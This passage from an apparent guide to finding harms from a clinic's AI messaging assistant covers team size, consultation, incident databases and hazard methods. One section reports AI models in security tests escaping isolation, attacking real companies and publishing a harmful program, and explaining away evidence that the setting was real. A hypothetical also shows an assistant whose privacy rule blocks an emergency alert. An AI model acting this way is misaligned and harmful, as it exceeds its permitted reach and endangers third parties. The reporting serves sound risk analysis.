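A refuge worker probably knows things about violent partners that nobody at the clinics knows. Pharmacists, interpreters and ambulance crews also have useful knowledge. The clinics can't invite them all, so they have to decide how many people to involve and which ones.

### How many people?

Usability specialists, who study how easily people can use a product, face the same question when they search a design for problems. Suppose each searcher has the same probability *p* of finding a particular problem, and everyone works independently. One person misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

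1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 30% chance of finding a problem, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 51% with two people, 83% with five and 97% with ten. Each extra person adds less because more of what they find is already on the list.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to 11 studies. In five, experimenters watched people use a product, and in the other six, evaluators checked a design against established principles. The probability that one person would find a given problem averaged 0.31 but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. Five people would find 47% of the problems at the low end of this range and 99% at the high end, so no single team size suits every system.

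The formula overestimates how many problems a group will find when some are much harder to find than others. Suppose any one searcher has a 55% chance of finding each problem in one half of an assistant's problems, and a 5% chance for each in the other half. The average is still 30%, but five people would find 98% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, or about 60% overall instead of 83%. Harms from AI probably vary at least this much, since most people would think of a wrong dose but few would think of a remedy made of lead.

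Usability evaluators also disagree a great deal. Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, *The evaluator effect* (2003), covers 11 studies in which several people evaluated the same system with the same method. On average, any two evaluators agreed on between 5% and 65% of the problems, depending on the study, and disagreement occurred among both novices and experienced evaluators. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 such agreement figures, with a median of 27%. In the study with the lowest agreement, four teams found 162 problems in a calendar program, and only one appeared on all four lists.

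The formula implies low agreement, so these figures are less alarming than they look. If two people each independently find 30% of the problems, they will have 9% in common (0.3 × 0.3) and find 51% between them. The shared problems then make up only about 18% of their combined list. Two careful people can therefore produce very different lists, and a manager who relies on just one will miss many problems.

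Some of the disagreement arises because evaluators watch different users. Sauro found that median agreement rose to 59% when they watched the same sessions. Even then, the results depend heavily on who is watching. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four videotapes. Of the 93 problems they found, 20% were reported by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. For severe problems, the figures were 41% and 22%. Some problems that only one evaluator reported may have been false alarms. Others may have matched a colleague's problem in different words. Sauro notes that only one of the studies explained how the researchers decided that two descriptions matched. Stating each harmful event in full would make that decision easier.

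### Which differences matter?

If *p*, a person's chance of finding the event, is zero for everyone, a team of fifty is no better than a team of five. A shared blind spot is a class of events that everyone is likely to miss.

Once the elderly man stops ringing the clinics, nobody notices his confusion. Suppose a doctor has a 5% chance of thinking of this harm, and a receptionist who used to take his calls has a 60% chance. In a group of five doctors, the chance that at least one would think of it is 23%. Replacing one doctor with the receptionist would raise that chance to 67%.

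Differences between participants are useful when they give someone knowledge the rest of the team lacks. A pharmacist knows from training how medicines interact, and a night nurse knows from the job what happens when two emergencies arrive together. Someone whose relative got the wrong medicine may remember how reasonable the instruction sounded, and someone who grew up with home remedies will know which ones people don't mention to doctors. A team can look varied and still lack all of this knowledge. For example, five programmers from different countries may speak different languages but have no experience of a busy waiting room.

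Knowledge of the method counts too. Nielsen and Landauer's data include a telephone banking system that three groups evaluated separately. On average, people with no usability training found 22% of its problems, usability specialists found 41%, and specialists who also knew about telephone systems found 60%. Nielsen (1992) calls this last group "double experts" in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*. The clinics are unlikely to have a nurse who also knows STPA, but they could pair a nurse with a safety engineer.

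One general AI expert can't stand in for all the others. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in 26.8% of answers, compared with 12.5% if the experts had chosen at random. The survey asked about concern, and someone who worries about one risk can still be good at finding others, but a team with a single AI expert is likely to emphasise the risks that worry that person.

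### Can a varied team beat the best experts?

Lu Hong and Scott Page report in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team of randomly chosen problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individual ones. People who argue for varied teams often cite this result.

Their problem-solvers were simple computer procedures. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) describes the model and repeats the experiment. A problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, and a higher point is a better answer. Each problem-solver has three different numbers between 1 and 12. It uses each number in turn, checking the point that many steps ahead and moving there if it is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. Members of a team take turns, each starting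 where the last one stopped. Over 1,000 rings, teams of the nine best individuals reached an average height of 92.5, while teams of nine random ones reached 94.8. The random team did better 97.6% of the time.

The best individuals lost because they were so similar. On one ring, all nine used the numbers 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the 12 available numbers. Nine problem-solvers chosen at random would use about 11.

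Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, but in 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it contained an error and was trivial once corrected. She illustrates this with six problem-solvers, none of whom always finds the best answer alone, though all six together do. A team of 50 chosen at random, with copies allowed, almost certainly includes all six. The best 50 from a random draw of 10,000 are almost certainly copies of the same individual, and together they do no better than that individual alone. The mixed team therefore does better, but employers don't choose between a mixed team and 50 identical people.

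Thompson also thought the computer experiment showed the benefits of randomness. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random team.

Kuehn's reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation. The most useful evidence comes from Grim and colleagues, who built teams to cover as many of the 12 numbers as possible. These teams did significantly better than random ones, so the benefit probably comes from coverage.

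Grim and colleagues also found that teams of the best individuals usually did slightly better when neighbouring points had similar heights, unless the problem-solvers had a much wider range of numbers to draw on. When heights are similar, the same numbers tend to work on one ring after another, which is closer to what people mean by expertise. Romaniega (2023) renews Thompson's criticism in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* and uses assumptions he considers more realistic to prove a theorem with the opposite conclusion, though he still regards diversity as important. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

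The clinics shouldn't rely on the theorem, and they don't need it. Hong and Page's teams look for one best answer, whereas a team searching for harms combines its members' lists, so an event is included if even one member thinks of it. Coverage is therefore valuable for a simpler reason than the theorem gives, as the example of the doctors and the receptionist shows. Ability still matters, because a person who would find almost no harms alone adds almost nothing to the list.

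### List alone, then together

Experiments on brainstorming suggest that putting everyone in a room and asking for ideas is a poor way for the clinics to start once they have chosen a team.

In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups talking together with the same number of people working alone. In 18 of them, the people working alone produced more ideas in total, even after duplicates were removed. Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. They found that the main cause was having to wait for a turn to speak, while leaving the work to others and fear of being judged accounted for little of the loss. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak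 whenever they liked.

Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed the loss in a 1991 review and found that it was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down. They gave more weight than Diehl and Stroebe did to social causes, such as unease in front of others. Under either explanation, the remedy is for people to write their own lists before anyone speaks. Klein's pre-mortem already works this way. In SWIFT, members call out their "what if" questions, so the clinics could add ten minutes of silent writing at the start.

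Searchers who write down their suggestions alone also stay independent of each other, as the formula requires. If a senior doctor opens the meeting with a story about a wrong dose, the next few suggestions will probably be about doses.

Discussion is still necessary afterwards. The harm to the patient on warfarin came from three decisions by three specialists, none of whom could have listed it without hearing about the other two decisions. Giving everyone a few more minutes alone after the discussion can help, because a colleague's entry may remind them of another harm. The brainstorming experiments mostly counted ideas on general topics from people with no special knowledge to share, so they may understate what a mixed team gains by talking.

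### Asking people outside the team

*Risk Discovery Canvas*, Patalay's one-page worksheet for AI teams, starts with who uses the system directly and who feels its effects indirectly, including people "upstream" and "downstream". For the clinics, the company that updates the language model is upstream, and the emergency department that receives patients on the assistant's advice is downstream. The department may be the first to notice if the assistant sends too many people or sends them too late.

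The clinics need different things from different people:

| Whom to ask | What they know | When | What to give them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and relatives | How they handle phones, medicines and appointments at home | Before the design is settled, then with a test version | A plain account of what the assistant sends and who reads the replies |
| Receptionists and nurses | Shortcuts, busy hours and what patients say in person | During an ordinary shift, without their manager | Their own rota and some realistic messages |
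| Pharmacists, interpreters, refuge workers | What a mistake in their field leads to | When there are draft events to check | The entries that concern their field |
| Independent testers | How to make a system misbehave | As soon as a version works, with time left to delay the launch | Test accounts and a description of the safeguards |

Frontline workers often know about obstacles that developers can't see from an office. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, which nurses were using at 11 clinics in Thailand. The program rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images for low quality, often because the rooms weren't dark enough. Patients whose photographs it rejected might have to travel to a hospital for an examination they turned out not to need. A nurse working in one of those rooms could have warned the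 developers about the light.

Independent testers have less to lose from bad news than staff who have spent a year on the project. This changes if the testers' next contract depends on a favourable report, so the clinics should agree with them on the fee and their right to report problems before testing starts.

Outsiders also need a specific question. Asking what they did the last time a message from the clinics confused them works better than asking "What are the risks of AI in healthcare?", which will mostly get answers drawn from the news. The team should withhold its own list of harms until they have answered, for the same reason it withholds the SWIFT checklist.

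### What do outsiders find?

Hammond argues in the CASMI article that people who know a field are well placed to predict harm there, so a company making tools for journalists should consult journalists. Several studies compare the harms that different groups name.

*Particip-AI*, an early study by Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), asked 295 people in the United States to choose a use of AI and describe what would happen if people misused it or if it worked badly. Of the answers about misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic harm. In answers about poor performance, the most common harms were economic (34%) and physical (30%).

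Some of the participants' concerns, including loss of trust in institutions (5% to 6% of answers), were missing from an expert list or less detailed there. The experts paid more attention to the people who label training data and to environmental harm, which fewer than 2% of the participants' answers mentioned. The comparison was by theme, so it doesn't show how many specific events either group would have found. All the participants used an online survey platform in English, which would exclude some of the clinics' patients.

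*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* helps explain the pattern. Its 960 American participants responded to scenarios covering 12 ways generative AI can fail. They were widely aware of failures that users can see in a reply, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting data they shouldn't have. The clinics can expect patients to describe well what happens after a message arrives, but will need someone else to ask where the model's training data came from.

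Experts differ among themselves as well. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents published with their models, with risks from research papers and harms from a database of real incidents. The table gives each category's share of the source:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
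| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The large gap in malicious use suggests that a team of developers should invite somebody who thinks about attackers. A small share doesn't prove that developers overlooked a harm, though, because a long list of technical faults would shrink the share of every other category. Researchers gave overreliance a share more than three times as large as its share of incidents. They may be overestimating it, or it may rarely cause events that get into a database.

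These studies show that groups with different positions emphasise different things, which is a good reason to consult more than one. None of the studies followed a consultation through to a finished product, so they can't show how much harm consultation prevents.

### The shared phone

Suppose an interviewer spends a morning in one of the clinics' waiting rooms, asking patients what happened the last time the clinics texted them. One woman says she heard about the message at supper, because her husband has the phone during the day. Three other patients say their families share a phone too.

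The woman doesn't mind her husband reading her messages, so she would have had nothing to report if the interviewer had asked about privacy. She has described a habit rather than a harm, so the interviewer looks for an event that could result from it by asking who else in the house gets texts from the clinics. She says her husband does. The team then asks a pharmacist what could happen if one of them acted on a message meant for the other.

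> A husband and wife share a phone, and both take a blood thinner. She is due for an operation, so the clinics' assistant texts, "Please stop taking your blood thinner today," without giving a name. Her husband reads the text while she is out, assumes it is for him and stops taking his own tablets. A clot forms, and he has a stroke.

The privacy officer had asked for names to be left out of the text so that a stranger who saw the screen wouldn't learn who was a patient. That was a sensible precaution for people with their own phones. The patient described the circumstance, the pharmacist identified the consequence, and the privacy officer could explain the wording. Probably none of them would have written the whole statement alone.

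The interviewer should read the draft back to the woman, who may correct it. She might say, for example, that the phone belongs to their daughter, who takes it to work on Fridays. The interviewer would then write down a second event, in which a text saying "come in today" reaches the patient after the clinic has closed.

A technician can then count the phone numbers that appear in more than one patient's file. The total will be too low, because it leaves out relatives who aren't patients, but it will show whether the problem affects a handful of families or hundreds.

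### Objections to consultation

Many critics see consultation as being for show. In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation and classed consultation as a form of tokenism, because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of machine learning in 2020, warning of "participation-washing". The clinics can guard against this by announcing beforehand which decisions are still open. If the texts, the launch date and the rules for relatives are all fixed, they should call the meeting a briefing. Afterwards, they can publish what changed. Patients have reason to be suspicious if 40 interviews have changed nothing.

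Sloane and colleagues also object that participation is work that organisations often don't recognise or pay for. Organisations should pay participants, which need not be expensive. Mun and colleagues paid $9.67 an hour for a survey that typically took 25 minutes, or about $4 per person and $1,200 in all. People interviewed for an hour should be paid better than that, and have their travel and childcare covered. Describing an assault to a stranger can also be painful, so the clinics should first ask the refuge worker what she already knows and approach survivors only about what she can't answer.

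The people who turn up also rarely represent everyone. This matters less for finding events than for estimating how common they are, because one person who shares a phone is enough to put phone sharing on the list. But chance will often leave small groups out. If 2% of patients are deaf, a random sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including a deaf patient, and the clinics would need 149 people to raise that to 95%. It is far easier to invite two or three deaf patients deliberately.

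Companies can consult outsiders on most questions without revealing secrets, though they often say they can't. A patient, for example, can explain how her family uses a phone without knowing anything about the language model. Testers need to know more and can sign a confidentiality agreement. It should cover attack methods that work and other patients' data, but it shouldn't stop testers from reporting a danger to a regulator.

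The hardest objection to answer is that nobody may have to respond to a warning. OpenAI overruled testers who had doubts about GPT-4o, and consulting more people would not have helped them. Each warning needs a named person who must reply in writing by a set date, before the launch if the possible harm is serious. That person can reply that the clinics have changed the design, that they have tested for the problem and not found it, or that they accept the risk, and explain why. If the person who raised the warning disagrees, they should be able to take it to someone who can delay the launch.

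This takes less time than it might seem. If 300 comments describe 60 different events, writing one reply per event at half an hour each takes 30 hours. The woman with the shared phone should get one of those replies, along with the new wording of the text message, because she can tell the clinics whether her husband would still think the message was meant for him.

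## What can past incidents reveal, and what do they leave out?

Records of past incidents describe events that have already hurt people, unlike the habit that the woman with the shared phone described. These events often happened in places with no obvious connection to a clinic, but the clinics' team can still use the records to find harms that neither staff nor patients have come across, provided it looks beyond the details of each case.

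### From an incident to a candidate event

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price and then applied, but the airline refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

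To someone running a clinic, this looks like a story about plane tickets. It becomes useful once the team restates the mechanism without the names: an organisation's chatbot describes a rule that is more generous than the real one, a customer spends money because of it, and the organisation then applies the real rule. Next, the team lists the conditions that the harm needed and checks whether its own system meets them. Suppose the clinics sell a yearly care plan that pays for some tests:

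| What the harm needed | Does the clinics' assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot and the official policy gave different rules | Yes. The finance office changes the plan every January and doesn't tell the people who write the assistant's instructions |
| The customer had no reason to doubt the answer | Yes. The assistant writes in the clinics' name |
| The customer paid before anyone corrected the answer | Often. Staff don't read routine replies, and the bill comes weeks later |
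| The organisation refused to honour the answer | Nobody has decided |

The team can now write a candidate event, which it still has to check with someone who knows the care plan:

> A woman asks the clinics' assistant whether her care plan covers a heart scan. The plan stopped covering heart scans in January, but the assistant says it still does. She has the scan and gets a bill for $1,200. To pay it, she stops buying her blood-pressure tablets, and two months later she has a stroke.

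The chatbot's reply to Moffatt included a link to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so the clinics shouldn't assume that a link to the price list will protect anyone.

The cause of the chatbot's error is unknown because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have repeated a sentence that a person wrote and nobody updated. A language model can also make this kind of error by inventing a rule. Both causes belong under the same event, but they need different tests. Comparing the assistant's instructions with the price list would catch an outdated sentence, while an invented rule might appear only when someone asks the same question fifty times.

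Suppose the assistant makes the opposite mistake and tells a man that his plan doesn't cover a scan when it does. He decides against the scan, which would have found a tumour. Moffatt discovered the error when the refund didn't arrive, but this man would probably never learn that he had been misinformed, and his case would never reach a tribunal.

Once the team has stated the mechanism, it can search the clinics' own records for signs of it. If the assistant has sent 60,000 replies and 900 of them contain "covered", "included" or "free", a clerk can check those 900 in 15 hours at one a minute. Any wrong promises the clerk finds are past incidents at the clinics.

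### Which incidents are relevant?

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) recommends finding relevant incidents by comparing what the systems are for. It calls searching by the name of the model or the company that made it the least reliable approach, because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most relevant accident may have involved a different model. Trustible, the company where Kornilova works, has a language model write a short statement of purpose for each incident and each customer's system, then measures how similar the statements are. The post gives no figures for how often the matches prove useful.

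If the clinics looked for incidents involving systems with a similar purpose, they would probably find Air Canada's, since its chatbot, like theirs, answered customers' questions about an organisation's rules. They would miss the one involving Waymo and school buses, because a driverless taxi and a medical assistant have very different purposes. Yet the same failure, in which an update gives one safety rule too much priority over another, could easily occur at a clinic. Suppose an update makes the assistant put its privacy rule first. When a daughter writes from her own phone that her mother, a patient, has collapsed, the assistant replies that it can't discuss another patient and doesn't alert the nurse.

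So the team should match incidents by mechanism as well as by purpose. This takes longer because someone has to read about incidents in other industries, such as those involving buses and plane tickets. An afternoon spent on 20 of these is probably enough to show whether it is worth continuing.

### Where to find them

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports on harms and near misses involving AI, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and editors accept or reject it under a set of rules that grows as new kinds of cases arrive. Most reports are news articles, and editors combine those about the same event into a single numbered incident.

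In mid-November 2026, the newest incident in the database was number 1828, which gives a rough idea of the database's size. It has grown quickly, with 148 new incident numbers from May to July, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton, who edits the database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

A single recorded incident can involve very different amounts of harm. In Incident 1824, a romance scam in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1825, a driverless bus in Japan hit a stone wall and injured nobody. A team looking for events can learn from both, but it can't measure how much harm AI does by counting incidents.

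The other large collection belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries in early December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on events that involve AI. Language models then select the events that qualify, write the summaries and group similar events. The same page gives the number of new entries as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

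Much of the difference in size arises because the OECD includes events that could plausibly lead to harm, which it calls hazards. Its entries for 1 December 2026 include a forecast that advanced AI could destroy $500 trillion of asset values, and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. Another entry, classed as an incident, describes a test in which AI models broke into a simulated company network, though it also covers real attacks in Canada.

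Some of the listed cases are useful. On the same day, the monitor listed the case of an Indiana state trooper who faces charges over alleged misuse of an AI licence-plate reader, including to track an ex-husband's car. The clinics' team has already considered a violent former husband who is registered as a relative. After reading the Indiana case, it might also consider a receptionist who uses her staff account to find out when a former partner has an appointment.

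### Six mechanisms of harm

Reading incidents one by one can leave a team with a pile of anecdotes. Hoffmann, whose study appeared at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted them by how the harm came about. The first version came from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and Hoffmann then checked it against a random sample of 200. Three of the six mechanisms are intentional and three are not:

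| Mechanism | Recorded example | A question for the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products | Does the assistant steer patients towards the tests that earn most? |
| Misuse | Trolls reported posts by minority creators until TikTok's software removed them | Could someone get another patient's account blocked? |
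| Attack on the system | Researchers made ChatGPT reveal phone numbers and addresses from its training data | Could someone extract another patient's messages? |
| AI failure | A program in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of the people it assessed | How does a patient challenge a wrong answer? |
| Failure of human oversight | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid | Would the nurse notice if the assistant marked nearly everything urgent? |
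| Integration harm | A gunshot detector in Chicago sent police out about 70 times a day, and they reached emergency calls later | Who waits longer while the nurse reads the queue? |

Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage because of where people have put it. The Chicago case suggests an event that the clinics' team could easily have missed, because it had been following patients who use the app. A man without a smartphone calls about chest pain, but the nurse is busy with the assistant's queue, and he gives up after the phone rings for ten minutes.

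AI failure was the most common mechanism, present in 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, since outsiders rarely know which model was involved. An incident can have several mechanisms. In the English-test case, the software was badly wrong and the reviewers failed to stop it, after which the UK government cancelled people's visas.

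### Harm to people who never used the system

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two researchers recorded who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong, and resolved each disagreement through discussion.

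Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Malicious use was a factor in 198 of them, or 40%, and many of these involved deepfakes, which hurt the person imitated or the people deceived. Invented facts, the failure people tend to associate with chatbots, were a factor in 56, but they were the most common cause when users themselves were harmed.

The finding depends on which incidents get into the news. Li and colleagues acknowledge that journalists may over-report deepfakes. A politician who sees a fake video of himself will probably complain, but a user who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never know it was wrong. An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found that the great majority harmed the person using the system. Generative AI may differ in whom it harms, but the two studies also used different methods,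 and the earlier one used language models to sort the incidents.

For finding harms, the exact proportion matters less than the reminder to ask who else could be hurt. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database added an altered video in which a Slovenian surgeon appeared to recommend a fake parasite remedy and call it "crazy" to use pills. The clinics could meet the same trick:

> A fake advertisement shows one of the clinics' doctors telling people to replace their heart tablets with herbal drops. A patient asks the clinics' assistant whether the doctor works there. The assistant correctly says yes. He takes this as confirmation, stops his tablets and has a heart attack.

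The doctor is harmed too, and she may never have opened the app.

Li and colleagues also found a kind of harm missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems" and recorded it 26 times. In one example, magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped taking submissions online. At the clinics, patients' own AI agents might similarly send a long, alarming message every hour until the patients get earlier appointments, and the nurse would have to read every message.

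When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been hurt, the researchers assumed the worst case, so some of the recorded harms are partly conjecture. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers treated the decision as a mistake. This is a sensible way to list possible events, but it makes the counts even less reliable as a measure of actual harm.

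### Tests that reached real companies

Public records contain only what someone has noticed and published. In 2026, one company's disclosure led another to search its own records, where it found incidents that nobody had known about.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

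Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The security exercises required the models to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises.

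The six runs made up three incidents. In four of them, a model attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. In another run, a model published a harmful program on a public software site, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, a model broke into an unrelated organisation and stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic also could not have relied on the victims to complain, because the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

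In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, Anthropic found a set of runs that the first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to four incidents across seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for a model to read, and the wider search found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

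Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a test. On this view, the models attacked real companies mainly because they had false information about where they were. In September, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and by pursuing their task recklessly.

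The July diagnosis relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. For the September diagnosis, researchers restarted the models partway through a run and changed the evidence they saw. When given clearer signs that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful program, acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped on its own in the July account continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

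Both diagnoses can be right. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But each diagnosis adds something different to a candidate event. The first suggests that a team may wrongly believe its test system is separate from the real one. The second adds a model that sees signs of the mistake and explains them away. Here are both at the clinics:

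> A technician tests a new version of the clinics' assistant with invented patients and wrongly tells it that the calendar is a copy. The assistant cancels a woman's biopsy to make room for an invented emergency. It sees a real phone number and a nurse's note from that morning but treats them as realistic test data. Nobody gives her a new date, and her cancer goes untreated for three months.

The July account alone would lead the clinics to check the calendar connection, while the September account would lead them to also test whether the assistant stops when it sees such clues in a safe copy. Because a diagnosis can change, it helps to record its date and source beside any event drawn from it, and to revisit the event when the source changes. The September account may change too, since Anthropic was investigating its own models and METR had not yet completed its review.

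A similar incident occurred elsewhere despite the publicity. According to Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in late October.

### What never reaches the record

Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those articles to the database. A dramatic crash is more likely to be included than a patient quietly missing a scan.

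Media attention also shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage while others have declined. A falling share could mean that a problem is becoming rarer, or only that editors have lost interest in it.

Using several sources helps less than it seems to, because they overlap. MIT's incident tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, and MIT warns of the same sampling bias. Hoffmann also used that database, and Li and colleagues used it for part of their work. If all of these sources show many deepfakes and few errors in clinics, that is largely one observation repeated.

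Some harm stays hidden because the people affected can't see its cause. Hoffmann reports that in the Arkansas case, despite persistent complaints, neither the agency nor the software's supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look. Li and colleagues recorded physical harm in only nine of their 499 incidents. This low count offers a clinic little reassurance, because a doctor who treats a stroke has little reason to ask whether a chatbot gave the patient advice the week before.

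Both collections behind the 499 incidents define an incident as a single event, so they are likely to miss harms that build up over months and have no specific date to report. For example, neither would include the elderly man who no longer rings the clinics.

Finally, incident archives contain only events that have already happened. In December 2025, a team looking for cases of a model entering a real company's systems during its own safety test would probably have found none, although the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened only weeks later. Anthropic admits that its testing had not anticipated the combination of mixed signals about what was real and an exercise with no intended solution within its scope. Kornilova and colleagues warn that finding no matching incident is not evidence that there is no risk. Lists written in advance can include events that have not yet happened, though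 they also have gaps.

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps in the record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found no comparable widespread system for AI. In late 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 required developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. TIME notes that these duties cover only the most serious cases and that reports to an authority don't automatically become public. A wrong answer about a C$650 refund would be far too minor to require a report.

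Most of what goes wrong at the clinics will be small too, so they need their own log. When the assistant books a patient for a day the clinic is closed and a receptionist spots it in time, nobody outside the clinic will hear of it. She can take a minute to record what the assistant did, how she noticed and what would have happened if she hadn't.

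## Do different methods really find different harms?

A team may already have a SWIFT log sheet, an FMEA table, a control diagram, a threat model and notes from the waiting room when it adds the receptionist's log. Each takes staff time, and a second method is worth that time only if it finds harms that the first one missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists examples of identification methods alphabetically and notes that not all of them will suit every developer. To choose which methods to use, a clinic with time for two needs evidence on overlap, meaning the harmful events that two methods or teams both find.

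### One clinic, two methods

The most direct evidence comes from a service in north London, rather like the clinics, in which pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) used this service to compare SWIFT with HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each method had its own workshop of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. All ten people worked on the service, and none had used either method before. The same facilitators ran both workshops in the same room on the same day, and both groups worked through the same diagram of the service's tasks, from getting a list of patients to ending an appointment.

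Two researchers then compared the lists. At first they agreed only moderately on which entries matched, so they added a category for partial matches. For example, the SWIFT group's "Unaware of patient transport needs" partly matched a broader HFMEA entry about patients' special requirements. The researchers settled their remaining disagreements by discussion.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
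| Full match in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ slightly because one entry sometimes matched two in the other list. More than half of the entries in each list had no match in the other.

The overlap varied widely between tasks. For measuring how quickly a patient's blood clots, each group listed five risks, and four of the five matched fully. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group listed five risks and the HFMEA group listed 13, with no full matches. Measuring clotting is a short, fixed procedure, so there may be fewer ways for it to go wrong.

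The two groups' lists overlapped no more on serious risks than on minor ones. The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None fully matched any in the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. The SWIFT group picked out three risks as most important, two of which were also in the HFMEA list but with lower ratings.

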